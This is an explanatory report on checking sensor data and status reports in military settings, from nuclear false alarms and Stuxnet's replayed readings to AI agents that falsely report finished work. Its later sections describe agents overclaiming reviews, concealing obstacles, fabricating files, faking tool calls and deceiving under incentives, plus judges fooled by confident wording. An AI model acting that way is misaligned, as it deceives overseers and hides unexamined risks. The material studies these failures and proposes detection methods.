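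Waiting for a second sensor takes time, and operators may have little of it. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine can take far less. The US armed forces therefore responded to warnings in stages. Bomber crews started their engines on the first ambiguous warning, since they could easily shut them down again. More serious steps required conferences of increasingly senior officials. Officers held 78 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Over those 18 months, only four cases reached the second level, and none reached the third, which would have included the president.

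### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Pentagon's command centre and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The three headquarters agreed because they were all looking at data from NORAD's computer, and simulated attack data had got into it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the congressional audit office GAO, says this was inadvertent. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), from the National Security Archive, calls it a distortion to blame a technician for loading the wrong tape, as many accounts do. Test software somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce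 the exact failure.

Warning staff resolved a faulty computer's false alarm by contacting the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. In another account, the organization says leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when the satellites had failed to confirm an attack.

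On one occasion, six minutes was nearly too long. The former defence secretary Robert Gates recalls in his memoirs that Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980.

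On that June night, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, says that in less than two minutes crews received the order to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles. But NORAD's screen, which received its data by another route, showed none.

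Duty officers had three reasons to doubt the attack. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that detect submarine-launched missiles, and these showed no launches. The displayed numbers changed in a way that made no sense for a real attack, and they differed between command posts. Hart and Goldwater report that every post concluded within minutes that the data were false, although the formal conference didn't end until 32 minutes after the first display. By then, the Pacific Command's airborne command post had taken off.

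Investigators blamed a faulty circuit in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test its links with them. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. Sending constant messages was a good idea, because if a link failed, the command posts would notice that the messages had stopped and would not assume that there were no missiles. The mistake was to combine the link test with a report on missiles. NORAD later switched to a format that gave only the state of the link. It also installed a display of its outgoing messages, which its staff previously had no way to see.

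After the first incident, engineers added a software check to catch the error. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the fault, the false attack appeared again and the new check failed to stop it. Crews started their engines once more. The direct sensor feeds again showed no missiles, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. That removed the suspected fault, but the 1981 audit found that NORAD still lacked the independent power supplies the auditors had been asking for.

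Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked because people recognised the errors and prevented any irreversible step. Their own evidence suggests that it also worked because the officers had sensor data that hadn't passed through the faulty equipment. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if Soviet missile tests had taken place at the same time. On 15 March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one appeared to reach the United States. If the circuit had failed that day, the satellites would have confirmed launches, though not hundreds of them.

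The senators also considered the opposite danger, that stray data could precede a real attack and staff might still be looking for the computer fault when the missiles appeared. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre that had to validate such warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite, the sun and a missile base in Montana had lined up so that sunlight reflecting off high clouds above the base probably caused the false alarm. The later reports seemed to confirm the first, but all five came from the same satellite, so the same reflection could have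 caused them all.

Petrov had no second sensor that could check the warning in time. Ground radar could not have detected the missiles until minutes later, and Physics Today reports that the radar showed nothing unusual. He relied mainly on his belief that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) says that he decided in less than five minutes and that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff.

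His reasoning did not depend on the satellite, but it was a guess about American strategy. It would have failed against an enemy who first fired a few missiles to destroy the command centres. It is also unclear what authority to launch existed that night, so nobody can say how close the alarm came to causing a war.

The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, in a different orbit, as a backup. Although it also relied on infrared, it could guard against this particular cause of error because it saw the missile fields from a very different angle, and the sun can't cause mirror reflections towards both satellites at the same moment.

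### AI in nuclear warning

Under current proposals, AI would process warning data while people would still make the decision. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI could help commanders make better decisions but must never decide for them. The next month Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

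Keeping humans in control doesn't guarantee that they have independent evidence. In 1980 the duty officers could reject NORAD's figures because they could see satellite and radar results alongside them. If an AI system merged those results into a single estimate before anyone saw them, the officers would have only one source, even if the satellites and radars were still separate. A fault in the AI could then show a false attack or hide a real one.

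AI would be an attractive way to filter out false alarms, as Russian engineers have already done by modifying their system to remove rare sunlight reflections. But there is a realistic danger that any such filter would also remove a real launch, so testers would have to measure both how often it misses real launches and how often it lets false alarms through. They could do this by running simulated attacks through equipment that has no connection to the live system. NORAD built a separate test centre of this kind after simulated data caused the alarm of November 1979.

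AI could compare the satellite and radar feeds, alert officers when the feeds conflict, and check that both are still working. Officers would still see each feed directly, so if the AI failed, they would have the two sources that showed the 1980 alarms were false.

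## Detecting faked or replayed sensor data

People detected the circuit fault of June 1980 partly because the display showed numbers that made no sense. But an enemy who has broken into a system can choose what it displays, and will usually choose something ordinary.

A normal display is then weak evidence, like the absence of flags at Minab, because it would look the same either way. In the 2,000-site example, suppose the enemy controls the video from 20 of the 100 threat sites and replaces it with old pictures of an empty road. The system reports all 20 clear and also misses 8 of the other 80 threats. That makes 28 of its 1,833 clear reports false, so the risk that a site reported clear contains a threat rises from 0.55 to 1.5 per cent. The software is as good as before, and its test results would still look excellent.

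### What the operators at Natanz saw

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, attacked the control equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, write that Stuxnet's creators wanted to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the operators. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, worked out from the code what the operators would have seen.

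The plant enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors can break if the gas pressure rises. The earlier version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure. The control-room screens would have shown normal operation throughout. The alarm software received the same recording, which contained no abnormal readings to trigger an alarm.

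A later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. Langner found that it suspended the normal control program for up to an hour at a time, rather than replaying recorded readings as many accounts say. While suspended, the program did not update the stored speeds, so any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last normal values. Rotor speed hardly varies in normal operation, so a frozen reading is as hard to recognise as a frozen picture of an empty road.

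It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. But these centrifuges broke often anyway, perhaps 10 per cent of them a year. The screens showed a grey dot for each centrifuge out of service, and the operators had been seeing grey dots for years. They could explain the one sign of trouble that reached them as routine breakage, much as the operators at Three Mile Island blamed a hot pipe on an old leak.

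### Adding a random signal

Engineers usually look for faulty readings by comparing each one with a prediction from a mathematical model of the equipment. Replaying old readings can defeat this check because they were accurate when recorded. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (2022) points out that when the equipment is running steadily, replayed readings are statistically identical to live ones, and an attacker can use them without understanding the equipment. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares the method to intruders replaying security videos.

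In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy now known as physical watermarking. Suppose a controller adjusts a cooling pump to keep a radar's temperature steady.

1. The controller calculates the best pump speed as usual, then adds a small random change that an attacker can't predict. The changes average zero, so they don't make the radar hotter or colder over time.
2. A model of the cooling system predicts the next temperature reading from the commands actually sent, including the random changes.
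3. The software subtracts the prediction from the reading. In live readings, the random changes have affected the temperature as predicted, so only ordinary noise is left.
4. A recording contains the effects of the random changes made on the day of the recording, and today's are missing. The errors are therefore larger, and the software raises an alarm if they exceed a set limit.

The test adds up the squared errors over the last T readings, after scaling each by its normal size. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of the method, give it in this form:

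g = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)ᵀ P⁻¹ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ), with an alarm if g > η

Here yᵢ is the reading, ŷᵢ is the prediction, P is the covariance of the errors under normal conditions (with one sensor, their variance), and η is the alarm threshold. With one sensor and no attack, g averages T.

Without the random signal, the alarm in many systems is no more likely to go off during a replay than during normal operation. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the ordinary detector "completely useless" against replay in these systems. The alarm does eventually go off in systems where small differences between the recording and the model's estimate grow over time.

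With the random signal and one sensor, the average of g rises to T × (1 + 2s) during a replay. Here s is the variance that the current random signal adds to the errors, divided by the errors' normal variance. The factor is 2 because the old random signal in the recording adds the same amount of variance.

Suppose s is 0.5 and the software adds up ten readings at a time. The average of g is 10 in normal operation and 20 during a replay. With a threshold of 18.3, the software gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal windows but catches a replay in only about half of the windows. With 50 readings per window and a threshold of 67.5, the false-alarm rate is the same and the software catches about 96 per cent. These figures assume that the errors are independent from one reading to the next. At one reading a second, the 50-reading test would give a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A crew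 would soon ignore it, so a real system needs a higher threshold and either a longer window or a stronger signal.

A stronger signal makes the equipment run less well, because the controller is deliberately departing from the best command. Engineers measure performance with a cost that combines deviations from the target and control effort. The random signal increases it by

ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q]

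where Q is the covariance of the random signal, V the price put on control effort, and BᵀSB the cost of the later deviations that the signal causes. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. Both ΔJ and the rise in g are proportional to Q, so doubling the signal's variance doubles both. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, accordingly look for the signal that detects most for a given loss of performance. In a machine tool the loss appears as a less exact cut, and *DynaMark* (2025) measures it as the tool's deviation from its intended path, alongside false alarms and the delay before the first alarm.

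Another design avoids this loss by having each sensor scramble its readings with a secret setting that changes from time to time, and the receiver unscramble them. A recording made under an old setting comes out distorted, which can reveal the replay, but the sensor and receiver have to change settings at the same time.

Liu and colleagues also report that the original method fails against some attackers who know how the physical system behaves. An attacker who can also read the commands can calculate false readings that contain the right trace. Most of the theory assumes equipment that responds in proportion to its commands, though *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends it to other systems. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, and the survey lists trials in real conditions as future work. An alarm doesn't prove an attack. A paper published by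 NIST, the US standards institute, notes that if someone opens a tank's intake valve and the level doesn't rise, the cause may be tampering or a faulty device.

The method also needs something that software can control. For example, software could turn a drone's camera by small random amounts and check that the picture shifts to match, but it couldn't do this with a fixed camera at a bridge.

### What a signature proves

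A digital signature can also protect readings. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a code from each picture or reading, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code. If it is valid, the data came from a device holding the secret key, and nobody has altered them since the device signed them.

Yesterday's picture still has a valid signature today, so the receiver must also check when it was signed. The sensor's own clock may be wrong. A better method is for a trusted server to send the sensor a fresh random number, which the sensor includes in the data it signs, and then to issue a signed, timestamped receipt for the finished file. The sensor must have signed the data after the server sent the number and before it issued the receipt.

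On 9 September 2026 Apple announced a consumer version, Apple Reference Image. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) describes it as an optional mode in which the main camera's sensor signs its data when it captures an image. The sensor generates its key pair during manufacture, and Apple says the private key never leaves the sensor. The phone sends the raw picture to Apple's servers, where software checks the signatures and time limits and converts the picture into an ordinary image file.

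Signing inside the sensor matters because a signature protects data only after it is signed. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes a chip that signs the sensor's output as soon as it is digitized. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that signing on an ordinary computer is much less secure, because a user with administrator access can interfere with the signing software.

If the sensors at Natanz had signed and time-stamped their readings, and the control-room computers had checked them, Stuxnet's 21-second loop would have failed the time check. But if the compromised controllers had done the signing instead, the false readings would have had valid signatures. Langner also thinks, with some uncertainty, that the attack changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal. A signature can't reveal a bad calibration, because the sensor itself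 produces the wrong reading.

Servers can also prove which program they are running, a process called attestation, but this reveals little about what the program does. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with a small model of Apple's arrangement. Two approved programs processed 27 photographs, passed the same checks and returned identical pictures, but one secretly kept enough data to reconstruct the small image it had worked on. Husain and Nguyen didn't test Apple's own servers and don't claim that Apple does this. An armed force that sends its pictures to a contractor's servers faces the same problem. Attestation also can't show that the approved detection software analyzes the pictures correctly.

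### Decoys, screens and altered objects

An enemy who can't alter the sensor data can still use decoys and camouflage. An inflatable launcher, a real launcher under netting and a gun painted to look like a pipe all produce authentic images, with valid digital signatures and correct timestamps.

The simplest version of this trick is to point a camera that digitally signs its images at a screen. In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) asked 43 people to sort 16 photographs into originals and pictures taken of a television. The participants were right 50.15 per cent of the time, no better than chance, even though they knew some of the pictures were fakes. A valid signature could make such a picture more dangerous by giving viewers a reason to trust it.

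The defence is to measure a property that the fake doesn't reproduce. Scoop compares the distances measured by a depth sensor with the distances that software estimates from the picture. A street on a television appears to be many metres deep, but the depth sensor measures a flat surface. On an iPhone, Scoop was about 95 per cent accurate, with almost no false positives. On a Samsung phone with a different type of depth sensor, accuracy fell to 74 per cent, with 18 per cent false positives. The test set was small, with 78 recaptured scenes and 44 ordinary ones, and the phones' depth sensors reached only about 8 metres. Scoop also fails against a three-dimensional model, which has the depth that its picture suggests. Military decoys are usually such models, so an armed force would need to measure something other than shape to detect them.

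Decoys mainly cause false alarms. If the enemy puts convincing dummy launchers at 50 of the 1,900 harmless sites and the system flags them all, only 39 per cent of flagged sites hold a threat, down from 49. An infrared camera may find no warm engine in a dummy, and a radar may get the wrong reflection from its fabric. But a real launcher that has stood all night is cold too, and the enemy can put a heater in a dummy. Adding a different kind of sensor helps because the enemy must then imitate several properties at once, which costs more and makes mistakes more likely.

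Altered objects can also fool recognition software when they wouldn't fool a person. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier mistook it for another sign in about 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. They designed the stickers using detailed knowledge of the classifier, which an enemy may not have. Testers can prepare for such attacks by adding altered objects to their seeded tests. Operators can look at the original picture as well as the label, though this won't help with netting that hides a launcher from people too. A radar reading helps in both cases if it doesn't depend on the object's surface pattern and can penetrate the netting.

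### Checks an operator can make alone

The convoy commander can ask for a live change in the scene, even without being able to add a random signal to the drone's controls or inspect a signature. The drone crew could swing the camera to a landmark that the commander picks on the spot, or a soldier in view could raise an arm a requested number of times. The request should go by a separate radio link, so that someone who controls the video link doesn't hear it. If the commander chooses at random among five gestures, a recording that contains one of them has a one in five chance of matching. The chance of matching three such requests in a row is one in 125.

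If checks like these exposed all 20 replayed feeds in the 2,000-site example, 8 of the remaining 1,813 clear reports would be false, a risk of 0.44 per cent. The commander needs to know the link's normal delay, or a good feed that arrives five seconds late will look fake. Passing the check shows that the picture is live, but an enemy able to edit live video could still leave the soldier in and remove the gun. The change should therefore take place as close as possible to the spot that matters.

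The commander can also compare the display with something in plain sight. If it is raining on the convoy, a drone picture of the road just ahead shouldn't show dry tarmac and sharp shadows. The lead vehicle should appear in the picture where it stands on the road. A driver can check a satellite position against a road sign, and a mechanic can check a fuel gauge with a dipstick. At Natanz, the later attack slowed cascades of 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions a minute almost to a standstill, then sped them up again. Langner thinks that experienced staff in the hall could have heard the speed change if they had taken off their protective headsets.

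## Checking status reports written by AI agents

An AI agent may report that it has reviewed every drone picture after opening only some of them, even when all the pictures are live and unaltered. The operator who receives the report has usually seen none of the agent's work.

### How an agent writes its final report

An agent works in a loop. Its language model writes a request to use a tool, for example to open the image of site 412. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another request, and the operator receives that message as the agent's report.

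The model writes this message as it writes any other text, by continuing with words that its training has made likely, and no program compiles it from the list of tool requests. After reviewing 1,600 images, the model can write "all 2,000 sites reviewed" because reports on reviews often end that way. If a tool failed, the only trace may be the line "file not found" among thousands of others. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, suspect that models often treat such lines as minor glitches and fill the gap with a guess.

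Training may encourage false reports. Developers often train agents by scoring their finished attempts, and a grader who reads only the closing message may prefer a confident claim of a full review to an honest account of a partial one. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) suggest this as one cause in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They also suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming it. They tested neither explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

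### Error, overclaiming and strategic deception

A false status report can be an error, overclaiming or strategic deception, and each calls for different evidence. If an agent opens the image of the bridge but fails to recognise the gunman, its "clear" report is an error. If it reports that it opened the image but never did, it is overclaiming. Strategic deception is a false report made to serve some goal, such as getting a good rating.

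| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Error | The log shows that the agent opened the image, and its report matches the results it received |
| Overclaiming | The log shows that the agent never opened the image |
| Strategic deception | The log contradicts the report, and false reports become more common when they pay or when nobody can check them. The agent may also have tampered with the log |

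The hardest thing to establish is whether an agent meant to mislead. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, an agent's log contained the line "Dose found: None", but the agent then reported a specific dose of a medicine. This shows that the agent had a record of finding no dose, but not that it planned to mislead anyone. Tampering is better evidence of intent. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

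The convoy commander doesn't need to know whether the agent meant to mislead, since an unexamined bridge is equally dangerous either way. The people who maintain the system do need to know, because the fix depends on the cause. They can reduce errors with a better image classifier and catch overclaiming by reading the log, but a deceptive agent might falsify any log it can write to.

### Reviews that agents never finished

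Smyth and colleagues measured overclaiming in September 2026 by giving agents collections of files to review. The five tasks were planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing a computer infrastructure and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fitted within each model's working memory, no tools were broken, and nobody pressed the agents to lie. The researchers even asked the agents in the prompts to explain how they had scoped their review.

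Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the omission. The share of incomplete runs with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

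An agent's status report can mislead by failing to mention unread files as well as by falsely claiming a complete review. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 10 per cent of its incomplete runs, but in another 66 per cent it said nothing about the unread files. An operator would probably take that silence to mean that the agent had read everything.

In total, agents falsely claimed a complete review 409 times, and they read something from every file 366 times. Even if they reported all 366 of those reviews as complete, more than half of their claims of completeness were false.

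The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could count how many the agents missed. Agents that read every file missed 32 per cent of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58 per cent. Agents that admitted they had not read everything missed 77 per cent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

Agents still wrote misleading reports when they delegated work to subagents, which are separate agents that do part of the work and report back. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation. Delegation increased the number of complete reviews, but when a delegated review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, much as an incoming watch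 officer can mistake a predecessor's inference for an observation.

#### The effect on 2,000 sites

Suppose an agent reports a fifth of the 2,000 sites clear without examining them. (The fifth is an assumption, because the 67.9 per cent is a share of reviews, not files.) If the agent skips sites at random, the 400 unexamined sites hold 20 of the 100 threats. It misses all 20, plus 8 of the other 80. Of its 1,852 clear reports, 28 are therefore wrong, and the chance that a site reported clear holds a threat rises from 0.55 to 1.5 per cent.

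The risk is still 0.55 per cent for the 1,452 sites that the agent examined and reported clear. It is 5 per cent for the 400 that the agent skipped, the same as before any examination. An operator can use the log to send only those 400 back for examination. Without the log, the operator can only accept the higher average risk or reject the whole batch, including 1,824 correct reports.

### Failed tasks reported as successes

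An agent can also complete every step it reports without achieving the intended result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines such false successes in two existing sets of test runs. In AppWorld, agents carry out errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. At the end, the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, and a separate program checks whether the apps are in the right state. The agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8 per cent) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

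That figure is a share of failures, like a miss rate, so it doesn't give the chance that a report of success is false. Advani also left out runs with no recorded status and two agent designs that always recorded "success" on finishing. The models, such as GPT-4o, date from around 2024.

Advani's other set of runs, customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, includes successes as well as failures, so it allows a rough estimate of that chance. Newer models completed 8,146 tasks and failed 1,730, and they claimed success in 616 of the failures. If they also reported success on every task they completed, about 7 per cent of their success reports were false. For example, an airline agent might confirm a refund that the database never recorded.

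False successes made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and nearly half in the retail tasks, but only 3 per cent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This may have prevented false reports, though Advani warns that one set of telecom tasks isn't enough to rule out other causes.

Guo and colleagues instead made tasks impossible and checked whether agents reported the obstacle. They gave 11 models 200 tasks of five kinds. The table shows how often, on average, the agents concealed the obstacle.

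| Obstacle | Agent concealed it |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 63% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 54% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72% |
| The file to be downloaded didn't exist | 61% |

In the third case, the agents answered from the wrong file without mentioning the switch. A military agent could likewise report from last month's survey of a bridge, without saying so, if today's image wouldn't open. When the file didn't exist, the agents wrote and saved a fake one in 45 per cent of runs without disclosing that they had made it up. GPT-5 never did this, but in 72.5 per cent of runs it concealed that the download tool was missing.

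Guo and colleagues call this "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Their definition doesn't require intent, however. With Φ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, deception occurs when

Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(record of actions, goal)

which means that the task looks successful from the report but not from the record. By the distinction above, most of this is overclaiming.

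Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When the researchers removed that requirement, concealment rates for three of the models fell from 88–95 per cent to 48–73 per cent. A military report form that offers only "clear" and "threat" may also increase concealment, so it should include "not examined" as an option.

### The effect of pressure and incentives

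*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* gave the agents no particular reason to conceal anything. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether having a reason changes how agents behave. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version contains routine instructions. The induced version adds one of four conditions: pressure, such as a warning that a late agent may be replaced; an incentive, such as a better ranking; an opportunity, such as a system that accepts the agent's review status without checking it; or a conflict between goals.

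A language model judged whether each of the nine tested models had misrepresented the facts, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The deception rates below are averages over the nine models.

| Type of task | Neutral | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the evidence | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing software | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks with several progress reports | 31% | 87% |

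Good behaviour in the neutral version did not reliably predict good behaviour in the induced version. On the long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3 per cent of neutral cases and almost 100 per cent of induced ones. In the tool tasks, incentives had the largest effect on eight of the nine models, while pressure had the smallest effect on seven. Combining conditions could reduce deception. With all four present, Claude Opus 5 refused the task far more often, and so deceived in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for an incentive alone.

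Because the two versions differ only in the added condition, the comparison is better evidence of strategic deception than a single false report. But some of the conditions are close to orders. In one example, the agent is asked to assess a claim against the evidence, but its department requires it to preserve the original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that complies may simply be following an instruction. The operator still gets a false report, and preventing it may require changing the instructions as well as the model.

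### What may carry over to military systems

The percentages from these four studies can't serve as error rates for a military agent. None of the studies tested a fielded targeting system, and their agents mostly handled documents, software and customer requests, not drone video. The tests were also meant to be difficult. Smyth and colleagues enlarged their file collections because smaller ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, Guo and colleagues chose obstacles that blocked the task, and Xu and colleagues added reasons to deceive. And models can behave differently when they detect a test.

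False reports do occur in ordinary work, though. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between software developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. In software development, the user can often discover the problem within minutes by running the program, but a commander who receives a false "clear" may have no quick way to discover the error.

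How far the problem carries over depends mainly on how much the agent controls. If a fixed program sends every drone image to the detection software and a language model only summarises the results, the model can't skip an image, but it can still leave failures out of the summary. If the agent decides which images to open, as the agents in these tests did with their files, it can skip a site and report it clear. The testers of the Pentagon's Agent Network should find out which design it uses.

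### Comparing the report with records and results

The simplest check is a short program, with no AI, that compares the sites in the report with the images the agent's tools returned and marks every site that has no image. In the 2,000-site example, it would identify the 400 skipped sites. If the agent then examined those sites with its usual miss rate, the agent would find 18 of the 20 threats there.

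The software that runs the tools must write this log and store it where the agent can't alter it, because METR found faked tool calls. The log must also record how much of each file the agent read. In 18 per cent of the runs that Smyth and colleagues counted as covering every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. For a drone image, the log should show which part of the picture the detection software processed and at what resolution. Otherwise, processing a thumbnail will count as an inspection.

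A log of actions can't show whether the actions worked. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables. It changed the program and reported that the tables would now exist, but the change relied on a routine that discarded every instruction for creating them. The log would have correctly shown that the agent edited the program, and only restarting the server exposed the error. Somebody has to check the resulting state, as with the valve at Three Mile Island.

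Asking the agent to check again may not help. In a session recorded in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to re-verify a feature item by item and confirm that it worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, but when the developer tried to use the feature, they got an error because a database column was missing.

A report can reach the correct verdict and still misstate the facts behind it. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an experiment in which all 122 final labels were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond their authorised scope. Checking only the final labels would have missed all 27. Misreported facts matter if the next watch relies on them.

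Checkers with little time should start with claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure contradicted the record. The sample is small, however, and *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that some models report a task as unfinished after completing it. In an operations room, that mistake could send a drone back to a site it had already covered.

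### Planted defects and evidence for each item

A test with planted defects can measure both how thoroughly an agent reads and how well it spots defects in what it has read. In the test by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported 83 per cent of planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 2 per cent when they hadn't. At those rates, if an agent doesn't read all the relevant lines for a fifth of the defects, about 59 per cent of the defects it misses will be ones it didn't read in full. The other 41 per cent will be ones it read but failed to report. A missed defect is therefore a reason to check the log, but it doesn't prove that the agent skipped anything.

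Operators can also require evidence for every item. The agent would have to produce a row for each of the 2,000 sites, rather than one sentence about all of them, with a link to the image, the time it was recorded and the share of the site it shows. A program would reject any "clear" report without a valid link and mark the site "not examined". A person should still open some of the links, since an agent can attach the wrong image. If 400 of 1,852 "clear" reports lack a proper image, opening ten at random gives a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

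A box where the agent describes its own gaps is much weaker. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6-sol 100 artificial work logs in which a database query had never returned its results. The model had to answer a question that depended on that query and fill in a record with a section for anything unresolved. In about 70 per cent of cases, it wrote that nothing was unresolved.

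The model made the same declaration, "Nothing remains open", in 99 or 100 of 100 matching logs in which the query had returned. The declaration therefore divided the odds of a missing result by only about 1.4, whereas a clear report in the 2,000-site example divides the odds of a threat by 9.5. The missing result appeared in the record only when it also appeared in the accompanying answer, so the record revealed no additional gaps. The model could notice the gaps, however. When Rocchia asked it directly whether any query had failed to return data, it answered yes for all 110 logs that passed the initial checks.

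Rocchia tested one model at a low reasoning-effort setting, and he designed the record format himself. His results still suggest asking "Which queries returned no data?" instead of "Is anything unresolved?" A program that reads the log can answer the first question more reliably than the agent can.

### Using a language model as the checker

Developers often ask a second model to judge whether an agent has finished its task. The judge may make the same mistakes as the agent, and the report's wording may also sway its verdict. Advani tested five judge models with several kinds of instruction and scored them by AUROC. On the customer-service tasks, this is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

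On these tasks, the best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full specification of what the agent should have achieved didn't help. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, regardless of what the agent had done.

The best score on AppWorld was 0.54, close to guessing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Advani compared false successes with failures that the agents had admitted. The agents had not completed the task in either case, so a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time could also have scored about 0.5.

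A simple statistical program that looked for telltale word patterns did better than the judges on the customer-service runs. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, so Advani recommends it only for deciding which runs a person should examine. It also needs 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind for each new type of task. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the program and the judges in 20 to 25 per cent of cases.

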